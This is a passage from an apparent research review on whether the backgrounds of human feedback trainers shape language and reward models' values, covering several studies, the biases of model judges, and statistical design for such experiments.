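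The first comparison covered 22 features of the American and British models' writing style on 30 neutral prompts. Three features differed clearly. The American model used more colons and a slightly more varied vocabulary, and the British model used more question marks. All three differences were under 0.3 standard deviations, and about one of the 22 features would be expected to differ this clearly by chance.

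The overall difference in style between the two models' texts was 0.147 on a scale from 0 to 1, but much of that is probably noise. The researchers sorted about 145 texts per model into 50 bins for each feature, and two samples of that size from a single model could differ by up to about 0.13. A classifier correctly identified which model wrote a text 52.7% of the time, less than one standard error above the 50% expected from guessing.

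In the main test, the researchers compared each model's answers to survey questions on subjects such as religion and the environment with the answers of people in each country. They found no reliable sign that a model's answers were especially close to those from its trainers' country. All four models matched American and British opinion better (a similarity of about 0.74) than Chilean and Mexican opinion (0.70 to 0.72).

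The American and British models matched their own countries about 0.02 better than they matched the other three countries on average, while the Chilean and Mexican models matched theirs 0.02 to 0.03 worse. None of these differences was statistically clear. The same pattern would also appear if the feedback had changed nothing, because the untuned model was probably already closer to American and British opinion than to Chilean and Mexican opinion. Comparing different models on one country's opinions is more informative. The British model matched Chilean opinion slightly better than the Chilean model did.

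The experiment might have missed a real effect for several reasons. It used a very small model, few pairs and only one model per country. The tests by Zhang and colleagues described earlier also suggest that PRISM's answers give people little to disagree about on values. And the experiment could find an effect only if feedback on everyday topics changed the models' opinions about politics, which is a lot to expect. It didn't test whether Chileans and Americans would train different models if they judged answers about politics.

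The small differences in style can't be attributed to taste either, because PRISM's participants chose their own topics. If Americans asked for more lists, their favourite answers would contain more colons, even if Britons would have picked the same answers.

### Learning altruism from a cooking game

People can also teach a system through what they do. *Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 190 White and 110 Latino adults in the United States, who played a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks in separate kitchens each have 60 seconds to deliver as many onion soups as they can. One has a much shorter walk to the onions and can place some on a bridge for the other, but loses time doing so. The participants didn't know that a program controlled the other cook.

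In the first round, Latino participants shared 0.24 onions per soup and White participants 0.14. This gap was about 0.4 standard deviations and statistically significant, but it was no longer significant in the third round. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that ethnicity, gender, age and politics together explained only 8% of the variation in sharing. Men also shared more than women, and that gap was larger than the one between Latino and White participants.

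The experiment also shows that recent experience affects sharing. In the second round, participants had the long walk, and a randomly chosen half met a cook who helped them. Those who were helped roughly doubled their own sharing between the first round and the third, while the others hardly changed theirs. A system trained on the third round would therefore have learned the effect of this brief help along with any effect of culture.

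The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to the values that might explain it. The program guesses how much each situation in the game is worth, works out how a player with those values would act, and adjusts the values until that play is similar to the recorded play. The researchers chose 18 numbers to describe each situation, including one for whether an onion lay on the bridge. The training data were 2,958 recordings of a participant carrying an onion, of which 476 ended at the bridge.

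Oliveira and colleagues trained one program on each ethnic group's recordings, one on only the recordings that ended in sharing, and one on only those that didn't. For each program, they divided the average value it placed on the steps of sharing an onion by the average value it placed on the steps of cooking with it. This ratio was highest for the program trained on sharing, followed by the Latino, White and non-sharing programs. The sharing and non-sharing programs serve as a check on the method, because their recordings were chosen to differ in sharing, and they ranked highest and lowest as expected.

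The Latino program also valued sharing more than the White one in six new kitchen layouts. These layouts are a fair test of whether the learned values carry over to new situations. They are not six independent tests of the cultural difference because, as with the seven models in the previous study, the programs used what they had learned from the same people each time. The researchers don't report training programs on random halves of the participants, so it is unclear how much two programs would differ by chance.

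Learning from behaviour avoids the distortion caused by rating habits, but differences in skill can distort the results instead. A participant who struggles with the controls may share fewer onions without being less generous. The experiment shows that a program can learn a group difference from people's actions. It doesn't show that the same groups would rate a chatbot's answers differently, or that a language model would learn the difference if they did.

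### A synthetic population and a single model

Berber and Oğuztüzün, in *Who Benefits from Alignment?*, replaced trainers with 5,000 invented Americans. Each had a personality profile and an age, gender, education and income drawn from census figures. They chose between answers to ten everyday problems about money, work and relationships. The researchers tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on all 50,000 choices together.

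Because this design trains only one model, it tests who benefits from a shared model and can't show whether different groups would train different models. A second copy of Llama scored, from 0 to 1, how well the answers before and after training matched what each synthetic person had chosen. Scores improved by 0.075 less for relationship problems than for money and work problems.

More educated people gained more, but only by 0.0008 per unit of education. The extra gain came entirely from relationship problems. If, for example, ten units separated the most educated people from the least, the gap would be less than 0.01. With 50,000 scores, a difference can be statistically significant and still too small to notice. Age and income made no clear difference.

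The much larger gap between types of problem is based on only ten problems, however many people judged them. If the model happened to do badly on one or two relationship problems, that alone could produce the gap. A study with 50 problems and 1,000 people would have needed the same number of judgements and given a much better estimate of the gap.

Llama also generated the choices, learned from them and graded the result. Berber and Oğuztüzün found a similar pattern for education when they hid or shuffled the profiles that the judge saw, so the judge's bias about educated people probably doesn't fully explain it. But a language model still made the choices by predicting what such people want. Separate models trained on the more and less educated halves of this population would have the same weakness, but they would be a cheap way to rehearse the analysis, including the random halves and the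 planted bias, before paying real trainers.

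## Measuring the trained models and testing the difference

After training some models on liberals' feedback and others on conservatives', a researcher measures how the models differ. A program can count some outcomes directly, such as the length of an answer or the names in planted signatures. For qualities such as warmth or fairness, researchers mostly use one of four measures.

| Measure | What it gives | Main weakness |
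|---|---|---|
| Model judge | Cheap scores for thousands of answers | The judge has leanings of its own |
| Ratings by people | How much people like the answers | Cost, noise, and dependence on who the people are |
| Opinion survey | How closely a model's answers match a group's | A multiple-choice answer may differ from what the model writes in conversation |
| Reward-model score | A number for any answer, the same every time | It reflects the reward model's own trainers and starting model |

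### Scores from a model judge

Researchers usually defend a model judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. Ali and colleagues, for example, found that their judge agreed with human experts 85% of the time. But overall agreement is not enough for comparing two models. In an invented example, two models both write emotionally aware answers half the time. The judge misses 10% of the aware answers from one model and 20% of those from the other, whose sympathy is less effusive. The models then score 45% and 40%, although the judge classified at least 90% of each model's answers correctly. This five-point gap is as large as the one between the liberal and conservative models in Ali and colleagues' study. Researchers should therefore check the judge's errors separately for each group's models.

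Political leanings are harder to check, because people disagree about where the centre is. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judges, one whose own answers had leaned right, one left and one roughly centre. On a scale where positive numbers mean left, their scores averaged 50.1 for a left-leaning text, −62.3 for a right-leaning text and 15.5 for a text meant to be balanced. The judges agreed closely, so choosing them from across the spectrum did not bring the balanced text to zero. The text itself may have leaned left. An error that is the same for every text cancels when a researcher subtracts one model's score from another's, but an error that depends on the topic or tone may not.

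In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the average score of three judges correlated at 0.626 with the average rating of three people on 100 political answers. The human averages are also noisy, so the judges may be somewhat better than this figure suggests, but they are still a weak basis for measuring a small difference between two models.

Judges also respond to features that have nothing to do with the question. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that the weakest of eight judges reversed 32% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, and that the stronger judges reversed 12% to 15%. The measured bias towards padded answers fell from 0.547 to about 0.13. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 such biases and found several in strong judges. Length is a particular danger because, if one group's feedback makes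 a model more long-winded, a judge that favours length may rate that model as kinder, safer and more helpful.

Judges make similar mistakes, so adding more of them helps less than it would if their errors were independent. A majority of three judges, each right 80% of the time, would be right 90% of the time with independent errors. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the formula in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* gives only 82%.

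A judge's confidence isn't a reliable guide either. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) had four language models label posts for hate speech, offensiveness and similar qualities. The larger models were more confident than the smaller ones when they chose a label that no human annotator had chosen. But three of the four datasets had only about six annotators per post, so some of those labels may have been reasonable.

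Some precautions take little effort. *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (2026) froze all its outputs before the final evaluation, then showed a separate judge two messages in random order, with no information about their source. *Poli-Bias* (2026) used a judge from outside the model families it tested and rescored every pair with a second judge from another developer. Two people also assessed 50 pairs without seeing the judges' scores. In a study of trainers' backgrounds, the human assessors should include people from each background group.

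### Evaluators from every group

Asking people which answers they prefer avoids the judge's leanings but introduces the evaluators' own. A crossed design solves this by having evaluators from every group rate answers from every group's models, without knowing which group's model wrote each answer. The evaluators should be new people, because the original trainers have already shaped the models to their own preferences.

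In this invented example, each figure is the share of comparisons in which evaluators preferred the trained model to the untuned starting model.

| | Liberal-trained model | Conservative-trained model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal evaluators | 64% | 52% | 12 points |
| Conservative evaluators | 58% | 56% | 2 points |

Both groups prefer the liberal-trained model, but liberals prefer it by much more. A researcher who asked only liberals would have exaggerated its lead. With $S(m, g)$ as the score that group $g$ gives model $m$, the own-group advantage is

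$$\big[S(m_L, L) - S(m_C, L)\big] - \big[S(m_L, C) - S(m_C, C)\big] = 12 - 2 = 10 \text{ points}$$

If conservatives liked all the trained models more, both figures in their row would rise and the result would stay the same. If everyone rated one model higher, the result would not change either. The result measures only how much each group's feedback produced a model that suits that group in particular.

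The closest large study compares commercial and open models rather than models trained by different groups. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models. Each participant wrote to two unnamed models at once and chose the better one. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over.

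Many of the lower-ranked models were nearly tied, so small changes in opinion could move them several places. But that should affect all three comparisons, so it doesn't explain why age mattered most. Differences in topic might explain it, because participants chose what to talk about. An evaluation of group-trained models should therefore assign the prompts at random. The researchers also work for Prolific, which sells access to participants and benefits if developers believe it matters whom they ask.

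The choice of question also affects how often people state a preference. Petrova and colleagues found that people declared a tie in only 10% of comparisons when they picked an overall winner, but in 65% when they judged trust, ethics and safety. At that rate, a thousand comparisons would produce about 350 decisions. If the trainers' background mainly affects how trustworthy a model seems, the evaluation has to use prompts where trust matters.

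### From survey answers to a distance

Researchers can use opinion surveys to measure whether a model has moved towards its trainers' views. They give the model a survey question, record the probability it assigns to each answer, and compare these probabilities with the share of the trainers' group who chose each answer. For ordered answers, they can measure the difference with the earth mover's distance, as in the tests of simulated trainers.

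Suppose 60% of liberals want more regulation of business, 30% want the same amount and 10% want less, while the model's probabilities are 40%, 40% and 20%. To turn one distribution into the other, 10 percentage points must move one step and another 10 must move two steps, so the distance is $0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3$. The largest possible distance with three answers is 2, so the alignment is $1 - 0.3/2 = 0.85$. The researcher then averages this alignment, $A$, over all questions.

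If the answers have no order, such as the names of religions, there is no meaningful distance between one answer and another. Researchers then often use the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares each distribution with the average of the two.

When a group has few respondents, a model appears less aligned with it than it really is, because a small sample rarely reproduces the group's distribution of opinions. If a group's true opinions on a five-point question were spread evenly and a model matched them perfectly, the expected alignment would be 0.81 with four respondents, 0.93 with 25 and 0.96 with 100. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore checked their group comparisons using references with equal numbers of raters. They also checked how often a model's most likely answer was the group's most common one, which doesn't depend on how spread out the distributions are.

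The own-group advantage is again the right quantity for group-trained models, with $A$ in place of $S$. When a researcher compares both models with the same sample, it removes any distortion that affects them equally.

### What reward models reward

Chatbots sometimes refuse to answer survey questions, and their answers can change with the wording. *Reward Model Perspectives* gets round this by studying reward models, which score any answer. Elle paired each question with every possible answer, had seven public reward models score the pairs, and turned the scores for a question into shares:

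$$P(\omega \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,\omega)}}{\sum_{c} e^{r(q,c)}}$$

Here $r(q,\omega)$ is the score for answer $\omega$ to question $q$, and the sum runs over all possible answers $c$. On PRISM's questions, alignment with participants as a whole ranged from 0.732 for one reward model to 0.930 for another. Elle concludes that absolute agreement depends mostly on the reward model and less on the demographic group.

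Part of this range could come from the scale of the scores. In an invented example, 45% of people choose the first of three ordered answers, 35% the second and 20% the third. A reward model that scores the answers 0.1, 0 and −0.1 has an alignment of 0.91 with these people. Multiplying the scores by 30 lowers the alignment to 0.65, although the model still ranks the answers in the same order. Developers can offset a larger scale by changing the penalty $\beta$, so two reward models with very different alignments could produce the same chatbot.

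The order of the groups is more stable. If one reward model matched a group relatively well, the others tended to as well, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the OpinionQA surveys. The correlation was higher among income groups (0.91) and party groups (0.83) than among ethnic groups (0.30). The reward models best matched people from the American South with less formal education.

This result is surprising because Occhipinti and colleagues found that model judges best matched college-educated raters. The two studies used different models and tasks, but the method may also contribute to the difference. A nearly even spread of predicted answers tends to match groups whose answers are evenly spread. If several reward models produce nearly even spreads, they would match the same groups even without having learned those groups' views.

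Elle also found that describing a group in the prompt had very little effect on alignment. Researchers therefore can't get separate measures of liberal and conservative preferences just by changing the instructions they give a reward model.

In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) took pairs of chatbot answers that PRISM's participants had rated and counted how often each of nine reward models preferred the same answer as the participant. For each participant characteristic, they reported the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement.

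| Characteristic | Largest gap in agreement, across the nine models |
|---|---|
| Gender | 0.8 to 5.6 points |
| Age | 1.0 to 5.4 points |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 to 8.4 points |
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 points |

The gaps for religion are partly due to the number and size of the groups. The highest and lowest of ten groups will usually be further apart than those of three, and PRISM includes only five Hindus. In the model with the 16.1-point gap by religion, a 5.3-point gap by location was statistically clearer, as one would expect if very small groups produced the extreme values for religion. The significance tests also treated every pair of answers as independent, although each participant supplied many pairs, so the p-values, some below one in a quintillion, greatly overstate the evidence. Participants also chose their own topics, and the gaps may reflect reward models being better at judging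 some topics than others.

In another test, Li and colleagues had language models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions as members of various groups. Non-religious answers scored about 0.6 higher on average than Christian ones. On the Bradley–Terry scale, that gap corresponds to preferring the non-religious answer about 65% of the time. But GPT-4o may be caricaturing Christians, in which case the lower score isn't evidence about how reward models treat real Christians.

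*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) made a cleaner comparison by keeping the answer the same and changing only the demographic detail in the prompt. The reward model it tested gave higher scores when the prompt described a white or male person. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) found significant gaps between groups in all eight reward models it tested, mostly with a similar pattern. It is therefore risky to use reward models as neutral measures of what trainers from different groups have taught a chatbot.

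Reducing the gaps can make a reward model perform worse. Li and colleagues retrained two reward models to give more equal scores to answers written for different groups. In one, the average gap in agreement fell from 5.5 points to 3.1, but its score on a test of difficult chat questions fell from 84.9 to 73.9. A reward model that gave every answer the same score would satisfy the new training goal perfectly but be useless, so any report of smaller gaps should also include how well the model agrees with each group.

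### Values from before the trainers arrived

A trained model's values come partly from the text it learned before anyone rated its answers. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured this in reward models, which developers usually build from existing language models, in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They gave ten reward models questions such as what the greatest thing ever is, in one word, and recorded each model's score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary.

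Reward models built on Meta's Llama ranked words about individual goals, such as "success", higher than those built on Google's Gemma did. The Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. One developer had trained both kinds of model on the same preference data, and the top word was "freedom" in the Llama version and "love" in the Gemma version. The same contrast appeared in the probabilities of the underlying language models, including versions not yet trained on human feedback.

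Christian and colleagues tested whether more human feedback would remove the difference by training reward models on both starting models with identical data and settings. In training on 77,000 preference pairs, the gap was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. With about 100,000 pairs from a different dataset, the gap between Llama and Gemma mostly disappeared, but reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed after 100,000 pairs. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed clearly after more than 630,000 pairs, though that team used a method designed to preserve some of the starting model's abilities.

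These results concern one-word answers, and the researchers seem to have trained only one model for each combination of data and starting model. The results are unlikely to be due to chance, though, because those from the researchers' own models agreed with those from the ten public ones.

Preference data matter too. Li and colleagues point to two reward models with the same starting model but different preference data, whose largest gaps by religion were 14.9 and 9.9 points. This comparison (unlike that of Christian and colleagues, who vary the starting model and keep the data the same) doesn't show whether the trainers' background mattered, since the datasets also differed in prompts and answers.

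The exact solution from the first section shows how the two influences combine. For answers A and B,

$$\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} + \frac{r_A - r_B}{\beta}$$

The first term on the right comes from the starting model. The second comes from the reward scores, which are themselves partly inherited. Suppose liberals' feedback makes the second term 1.5 in favour of warm answers and conservatives' feedback makes it 1.0. The invented rates below show the results for two different starting models.

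| Warm answers before training | After liberals' feedback | After conservatives' feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 23% |
| 50% | 82% | 73% |

Changing the trainers moves the result by 9 or 10 points, and changing the starting model moves it by about 50. If the starting rates were 50% and 52%, the trainers would account for nearly all the variation. The share of a model's values that comes from its trainers therefore depends on which starting models and groups a study compares, and on how much feedback it uses. The starting model can have an especially large effect in small experiments such as Ali and colleagues', because they use far less feedback than the 100,000 pairs that brought Llama and Gemma close together.

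Comparing the two groups' models is still valid because both start as copies of the same model, so an average difference between them comes from the feedback. But a clear difference doesn't mean that trainers have a large influence overall.

### One training run is one observation

A researcher can collect as many answers from a trained model as the budget allows. Suppose a researcher trains one model on each group's feedback and collects 5,000 answers from each, of which 61% and 57% are warm. An ordinary test treats these as 10,000 independent observations and finds a gap four standard errors from zero. But if retraining the same model with another random seed typically changes its rate by 3 points, two models trained on identical feedback would typically differ by about 4.2 points, so the observed gap of 4 points is unremarkable.

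The 5,000 answers measure this particular model's behavior precisely but give no information about how the next run would turn out. To compare training procedures, researchers should reduce each run to one number, such as its share of warm answers, and compare those numbers between groups, or use a mixed-effects model with a random effect for run. Christian and colleagues similarly grouped their results by reward model when they studied the ten public reward models.

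For runs with standard deviation $\sigma_R$, the number needed in each group to detect a difference $\delta$ is

$$n_R = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma_R^2}{\delta^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. To detect a difference of 0.04 when runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.03 (an illustrative value), the formula gives $2 \times 7.84 \times 0.0009 / 0.0016$, or about nine runs per group. Ten is safer, because the researcher must estimate the standard deviation from the same few runs. With three runs per group, the difference would have to be about 0.07 or larger to have the same 80% chance of being detected.

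### Trainers, items and runs

Nine runs per group would be enough if the trainers were the only people of interest. To generalise to other trainers from the same groups, and to other items, the researcher has to count those sources of error as well. If both groups judge the same items, the variance of the estimated difference between their models is roughly

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Delta) \approx \frac{2\sigma_T^2}{n_T} + \frac{\sigma_I^2}{n_I} + \frac{2\sigma_R^2}{n_R} + \frac{2\sigma_E^2}{n_E}$$

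- $n_T$ is the number of trainers per group, and $\sigma_T$ is how much individual trainers of one group differ in their effect on the model.
- $n_I$ is the number of items, and $\sigma_I$ is how much the difference between the groups varies from item to item.
- $n_R$ is the number of training runs per group, and $\sigma_R$ is the variation between runs on the same feedback.
- $n_E$ is the number of test answers that the researcher scores per group, and $\sigma_E$ is the variation between answers from one model.

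The formula assumes that a model responds roughly to the average of its trainers' judgements. This can fail near the point where a pool's preference flips, but the formula is still useful for planning. For example, a study might have 100 trainers per group, 500 items, nine runs and 2,000 scored answers per run, with $\sigma_T$ and $\sigma_I$ at 0.2, $\sigma_R$ at 0.03 and $\sigma_E$ at 0.5.

| Change to the study | Term it reduces | Standard error |
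|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.3 points |
| Ten times as many scored answers | Answers | 3.3 points |
| Twice as many items | Items | 3.3 points |
| Twice as many runs | Runs, and slightly answers | 3.2 points |
| Twice as many trainers | Trainers | 2.7 points |

Scoring more answers is the easiest way to enlarge the study, but it barely reduces the standard error here. Detecting a difference of 4 points with 80% power requires a standard error of about 1.4 points, and with nine runs, the variation between runs alone produces one nearly that large. About 1,000 trainers per group, 1,000 items and 30 runs would be enough. These values of $\sigma$ are invented, so a pilot study has to estimate the real ones. Repeated runs on the same feedback show $\sigma_R$, and the random halves of trainers described in the previous section help to estimate $\sigma_T$.

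### More raters or more items

A budget for judgements can pay for more trainers or for more judgements from each. Suppose one more trainer costs as much to recruit and survey as $c$ extra judgements, and let $\rho$ be the share of the variation in single judgements that comes from lasting differences between trainers. A standard result from survey sampling gives the most efficient number of judgements per trainer:

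$$m = \sqrt{c \cdot \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

With $c$ at 20, the best number of items per person is about nine if $\rho$ is 0.2 and about 19 if $\rho$ is 0.05. Beyond that, the money is better spent on recruiting another person. Ali and colleagues asked each participant about only five items, while the median trainer in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons. Collecting 67 per person is wasteful for estimating an average gap, though it is valuable for learning the habits of individual trainers.

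Researchers must also choose how many people from each group judge each item. With 2,000 judgements per group, they could cover 2,000 items once or 200 items ten times. The first plan is usually better for estimating the average gap between groups, because it reduces the error from the choice of items. If $\sigma_I$ is 0.2, that error is 0.4 points with 2,000 items and 1.4 points with 200.

The second plan is better for finding which items divide a group, or for comparing whole distributions of ratings. A useful compromise is to have one person per group judge most items and many people judge a smaller set.

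### Why interactions need so many runs

To test whether a detailed guideline narrows the gap between models trained by liberals and models trained by conservatives, the researcher needs four sets of models, one from each group of trainers with the guideline and one from each without it. Each set adds its own noise, so the variance from training runs is $4\sigma_R^2/n_R$, compared with $2\sigma_R^2/n_R$ for a comparison of two sets.

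If runs vary by 0.03, detecting a simple difference of 0.04 takes nine runs in each of two sets, or 18 in total. Detecting an interaction of 0.04 takes 18 runs in each of four sets, or 72 in total. But the guideline is unlikely to remove the whole gap. If it halves a gap of 0.04, the interaction is only 0.02, and the study needs about 71 runs per set, or 284 in total, which is about 16 times as many as the simple comparison. If each set uses different people, the number of trainers grows by the same factor.

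It is much cheaper to test such interactions on the ratings first, and to train models only if the ratings show a clear result. This approach could miss a difference that is too small to notice in the ratings but that optimisation would magnify.

### Many comparisons and many ways to compare

A study with several groups, outcomes and starting models can easily involve a hundred tests, so it needs a correction for chance findings. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Christian and colleagues, for example, required a p-value below 0.00125 in one set of comparisons. The correction keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%, but it also misses many real differences.

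The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Elle used for some tests, instead limits the expected share of false positives among the findings. The researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its position in the list times $0.05/m$, and counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant. For example, if the five smallest of ten p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019 and 0.030, their thresholds are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025. If the other five p-values are all above their own thresholds, the first four results are significant. Bonferroni would accept only the first two.

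No correction can account for tests that a researcher ran and didn't report. A researcher's choices include the judge, the test prompts, when to stop training and the value of $\beta$. Four judges, three sets of prompts and two stopping points give 24 versions of one comparison. If the tests were independent, at least one would be significant by chance 71% of the time. They usually overlap, so the true figure is lower, but still far above 5%.

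Preregistration limits this freedom. Before collecting feedback, the researcher deposits a dated plan in a public registry. For a study of trainers, the plan should name:

- the groups, and the question and answers that assign people to them
- one main outcome, with the judge and its exact instructions
- the rule for turning ratings into preference pairs and for excluding careless trainers
- the training settings, and the numbers of trainers, items and runs
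- the smallest difference that would matter in practice

Researchers can still explore the data afterwards, as long as they label those results as exploratory and test the most interesting ones on new trainers.

### Showing that a difference is too small to matter

A nonsignificant result doesn't show that background has no effect, because the study may have been too small to detect one. To support a claim of no meaningful effect, the researcher needs an equivalence test. The researcher first sets a margin, the smallest difference that would matter in either direction. The result supports equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between the negative and positive values of that margin. The interval is 90% because the test combines two one-sided tests at 5% each, one against each limit.

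Suppose the margin is 3 points in either direction and the estimated difference is 1 point. With a standard error of 1.4 points, the interval runs from −1.3 to 3.3. It includes zero and extends past 3, so the researcher can neither claim a difference nor rule out one that matters. With a standard error of 0.8 points, the interval would run from −0.3 to 2.3, and the researcher could claim equivalence.

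Showing that two groups are equivalent can take as much data as finding a difference between them. If background has no effect and runs have a standard deviation of 3 points, a study needs about 10 runs per group for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 4 points, and about 39 for equivalence within 2 points. These counts again leave out the uncertainty from sampling trainers. In the example with 100 trainers per group, that uncertainty alone extends the 90% interval 4.7 points to each side of the estimate, so even an estimate of exactly zero could not establish equivalence within 4 points, however many training runs the study used.
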